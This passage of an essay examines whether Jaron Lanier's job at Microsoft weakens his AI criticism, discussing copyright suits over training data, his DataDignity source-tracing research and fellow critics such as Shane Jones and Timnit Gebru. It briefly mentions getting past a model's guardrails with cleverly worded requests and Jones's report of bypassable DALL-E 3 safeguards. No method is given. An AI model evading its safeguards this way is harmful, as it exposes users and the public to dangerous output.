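Lanier's job could weaken his criticism even if nobody at Microsoft tells him what to write. An employee has a salary, colleagues and a research budget to lose, and he can protect them through his choice of subjects. Lanier may have done this without meaning to. In his UnHerd interview he discussed Boeing's sales methods and pilot training in detail, but when he mentioned chatbots "getting really weird with people", he didn't name the one Microsoft had released three months earlier. Microsoft also benefits, because having a famous critic on the staff makes it look open, and he does it little harm if he mostly attacks advertising and social media, which matter much less to Microsoft than to Google or Meta.

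The objection that Microsoft employs him affects some of his statements more than others. His case for tracing an AI output to its human sources depends on premises that readers can check without knowing who pays him. But the audience has only his word that work on guardrails is why nothing terrible happened in the first year and a half, or that Microsoft's customers get clearer answers if they follow his advice, and he has an interest in both claims.

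Few journalists seem to have made this charge. NAB Amplify came close in 2024, when Lanier published another *New Yorker* essay, "How to Picture A.I.", the day after Elon Musk sued OpenAI on 29 February for putting profit before humanity. The site noted that because Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, the essay could look like an attack on Musk. It then dismissed the idea because Lanier was "too smart and liberal an operator for that", which praises him but doesn't disprove it. A better defence is that Lanier had almost certainly finished the essay before the lawsuit, since it came out only a day later. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) praises him for predicting that the internet would enrich a handful of technology companies, but doesn't mention that he works for one of them.

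Read asked Lanier whether his job made a calm view of AI easier. Most of his reply was about his freedom to speak his mind and the need for critics inside and outside, which didn't address her question. A person can be free to say what he thinks and still think it partly because of where he works. His admission that "one is always somewhat compromised" is fair, but he didn't say which of his opinions he had in mind, so a listener can't make allowances for it.

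### "A wash"

Lanier gave a fuller answer years earlier, on the question-and-answer page he wrote soon after joining Microsoft Research. He joked that he had so many conflicts of interest in Silicon Valley that he hoped they left him "suspended in mid-air, perfectly balanced and objective". Google had bought a company where he was chief scientist, so he had probably had more financial reason to praise Google than to praise its competitors. He thought his conflicts and "counter-interests" at Microsoft came out as "a wash", because he disliked funding the internet through advertising, which was Bing's business, but liked paid content, which was Xbox's.

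Conflicts of interest don't cancel out like this, because someone with reasons to go easy on Google and on Microsoft may go easy on both. The Xbox example shows only that part of Microsoft's business already suited him.

He was more candid about Bing. He felt good about helping with it when he could, because a stronger competitor might weaken Google's hold on online advertising. He asked himself whether this was a contradiction and answered, "Maybe to a degree", adding that nobody knew the best way to improve things and that he was "covering all the bases". He also argued that people can earn a living under the existing rules while campaigning to change them, since some rules have to change for everyone at once. That is a good defence of taking the job, because the internet would run on advertising whether or not Lanier worked for Microsoft, but it doesn't address the worry about what he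 leaves out.

The same page contains some of the best evidence for the objection. Lanier asked himself whether he used to criticise Microsoft more and conceded that there was "some truth to that". In the late 1980s and early 1990s he was angry with the company, partly because Windows was unstable, and he wrote an article for *Wired* about how cloud computing could challenge Microsoft, but the magazine never ran it. When he wrote the page, he considered Windows 7 the best software of its kind and thought Microsoft had "more potential and incentive" than any other company to make software that is good for people. He may have been right, since Windows had improved a lot. But his opinion of Microsoft rose in the same years that he came to work there, and even he would find it hard to say how much the job contributed.

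### Paying for training data

Lanier's views and Microsoft's interests seem to conflict most over whether AI companies should pay the people whose work they use. *The New York Times* sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. In 2026 it reframed the suit to focus more on Microsoft (World IP Review, *New York Times reframes OpenAI suit, sharpens focus on Microsoft*, 2026). That September, Microsoft asked a federal court in Manhattan to rule that training on books and news articles is fair use, the American copyright doctrine that allows some copying without permission (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*).

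The *Times* and other news publishers replied on 23 October with a 76-page brief. They argue that neither training on their articles nor retrieving them to answer a user's question is fair use (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). A week later OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs on its side, including one from the US government, and accused the *Times* of pursuing "an undeserved payday". The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, thinks that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers' claims cover 10.8 million works and that the judge had not ruled by early November.

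If Microsoft wins, it can train on published work without owing the writers anything, but Lanier thinks the most important contributors should get paid. His description of the models is also awkward for the company. Supporters of fair use argue that developers analyse works during training and don't copy them for anyone to read. Lanier told Read that the GPT programs are "giant mash-ups of human creations", which a publisher's lawyer could quote against Microsoft. The company is unlikely to have asked him to say this.

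But data dignity threatens Microsoft less than it first appears to, because Lanier usually talks about paying people later. He told Read that he wanted "an economy in the future" that pays important contributors. In May 2026, the Foresight Institute described his proposal as kinds of creative work that don't exist yet, for people who contribute to AI. Neither version obliges Microsoft to pay for articles that OpenAI has already used, which is what the *Times* wants. A company could deny in court that it owes anything for past use and still support paying for valuable data in future. Microsoft already pays for some material, reportedly including non-fiction books from HarperCollins, and it could afford a general duty to pay more easily than a start-up could. Lanier deserves some credit for independence here, but he would deserve more if he had said that the *Times* ought to win, which he doesn't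 appear to have done.

### Views that suit the company

Lanier's refusal to sign the pause letter was convenient for Microsoft, which had released Bing Chat six weeks earlier and had just committed billions more to OpenAI. One of his reasons, that nobody had said what progress would end the pause, is sensible regardless of who employs him. But a pause would have been expensive for Microsoft, so anyone inclined to take his word on the question has good reason to also ask someone with nothing at stake.

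His claim that there is no new being inside a chatbot also fits what Microsoft's leaders now say. On 16 September 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, published an essay criticising Anthropic's efforts to make its model Claude more humanlike. He wrote that Anthropic was effectively "training Claude that it may be conscious" and entitled to the freedoms and legal rights of people, and that this would make AI harder to contain (CBS News' *AI doesn't have rights or feelings* (2026)). Microsoft AI had just published a code of conduct that starts from the premise that "people matter more than AI" (quoted in Manton Reece (2026)). Lanier had made a similar point to Read in 2023, saying that "we should believe in people over computers".

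The two men reach the same conclusion from different beliefs. Suleyman worries about controlling something "more capable and more intelligent than all of humanity", so he thinks such a system exists or soon will. Lanier thinks that way of talking is the mistake, and Suleyman's superhuman system resembles the "super alien angel" that Lanier made fun of at Brown.

Their agreement on the practical point doesn't show that either influenced the other. Lanier attacked this way of thinking about computers in his 2000 essay "One-Half of a Manifesto", years before he worked for Microsoft, so he didn't get the view from his job. The view may help explain why he has lasted there, since a company is more likely to keep a critic whose main thesis it can tolerate. Suleyman joined only in 2024 and could have got his opinion from many other places. His essay also makes criticism of a business partner look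 less remarkable, because Microsoft has invested in Anthropic.

Microsoft has less reason to like other parts of Lanier's thesis. If there is nobody in the machine, a company can't blame the machine when a chatbot frightens a customer, and its engineers and managers are responsible. Lanier also argues that treating AI as a creature "lets corporations own the work of millions", according to the description of the Futurology podcast episode *The big lie behind AI with Jaron Lanier and Grant Slater*. A Microsoft executive can easily accept his view of consciousness while ignoring this argument about ownership.

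Even his economic warnings are no longer unusual at Microsoft. In June 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that AI dominance could "hollow out entire industries" (Moore, 2026, *'The last thing any of us want'*). Lanier made a similar prediction about the internet in *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). Publishing it then took more independence than it would now that the chief executive gives similar warnings.

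### The training-data project

A critic who accepts the compromises of working inside a company should be able to change something there. Lanier's best example of such a change is a research project on tracing the influence of training data. Kevin Scott's team was already working on data dignity in 2019, and Microsoft later advertised a summer 2025 research internship called "Training-Time Provenance (Data Dignity)".

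Microsoft gave two reasons for the work in its advertisement, *Research Intern*. The first was safety. A cleverly worded request might get past a model's guardrails and draw on articles about bomb making, and a tool that identified those articles would reveal what the user wanted. The second was data dignity, including "potentially pay" for people who contribute valuable data to "unforeseen kinds of models we will want in the future". Microsoft hoped this would lead to new creative professions, so that a society with very capable AI wouldn't have to rely solely on a universal basic income. It referred applicants to "There Is No A.I." for more. A TechCrunch report, *Microsoft is exploring a way to credit contributors to AI training data* (2025), said Lanier was reportedly involved.

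About two years after the essay, Microsoft was recruiting people to attempt what it proposed. This is real influence, but on a small scale, since the post was a 12-week internship, mainly for doctoral students, who would train small language models in ways that preserve a record of their sources. Microsoft Research has also claimed data dignity as one of the foundational technologies its people developed, and credits it to Lanier.

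In May 2026, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier published *DataDignity*, which tested whether a program could trace a language model's answers to the articles behind them. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and events that don't exist, then trained nine openly available models further on these articles and reworded versions of them. Since the facts were invented, the models could hardly have learned them anywhere else. The researchers then asked each model questions about the articles. To make the answers harder to trace, they added decoys that kept an article's subject and much of its wording but removed or altered the facts needed for the answer.

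Their best program learned from examples to score the true source above the decoys and other similar documents. On average, it placed a correct source among its top ten candidates for 52.2% of answers, compared with 37.3% for the best of eleven existing search methods. It reached 77.2% when the researchers worded the question plainly but only 17.7% when they asked indirectly. A second method, which needed no such training, averaged 42.3%. It combined an ordinary text search with a comparison between the words of the answer and the activity that each document produced inside the model.

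Li and colleagues found the largest gains over ordinary search on the larger models in their test. This is encouraging, but the biggest had only about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and leading commercial models are far larger. Nobody could run a payment system on these results. Each invented fact comes from one article and its rewordings, while an ordinary answer may draw on thousands of documents. The program also looks for a document that supports the answer without measuring how much that document influenced the model, which anyone dividing up money would need to know. The advertisement was for models that keep track of their sources during training, but the paper's method searches for the sources afterwards.

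The researchers call their system an "audit aid" for human reviewers and warn against using it to assign legal responsibility automatically. That warning is justified, because the program misses the source almost half the time. A reader might still suspect that Microsoft's lawyers influenced it, since a tool that worked on real news articles could help publishers show what a model had used, but the researchers do mention copyright audits as a possible use. The tests did not involve pay, which the advertisement had raised.

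There is no public sign that Microsoft has added the method to a product or paid anyone because of it. Lanier has had more success with Together Mode, a feature he helped create for Teams in 2020 that shows people on a video call sitting together in one virtual room. Microsoft could add Together Mode without changing how it makes money.

### Whether other employees have the same freedom

Microsoft has another in-house critic in Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft Research whose 2021 book *Atlas of AI* is about the labour, minerals and data that the industry consumes. But Crawford and Lanier mostly criticise the industry in general, and employees who object to a particular product can have a harder time.

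Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager, concluded in late 2023 that users could get around the safeguards on DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. He posted an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the generator and, by his account, took the letter down after Microsoft's legal department told him to. In March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. He said that Copilot Designer, Microsoft's tool built on DALL-E 3, produced violent and sexualised images, and that Microsoft had refused to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. Microsoft replied that it had internal channels for such concerns and appreciated employees who tested its technology. It had said earlier that the technique he reported did not bypass the safety filters in its own image tools. After his March letters, Microsoft blocked some of the requests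 he had complained about.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI until December 2020. She had co-written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models, and Google asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru set conditions for staying. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Google also said that the paper ignored relevant research and that her team had submitted it for internal review too late. Gebru had also sent colleagues an email criticising Google's record on diversity, and a manager gave that email as a reason for ending her employment at once. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes language models as stitching together pieces of text without reference to meaning, which is close to what Lanier told Read in 2023.

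Gebru's dispute was also about her managers and Google's review process, so the similarity doesn't prove that Microsoft is more tolerant than Google. Jones is the closer comparison because he also worked for Microsoft and criticised technology from the same partner. He reported a specific fault and asked Microsoft to take a product off the market. Lanier doesn't appear to have done that in public, so his long career at Microsoft is poor evidence of how the company would react if he did.
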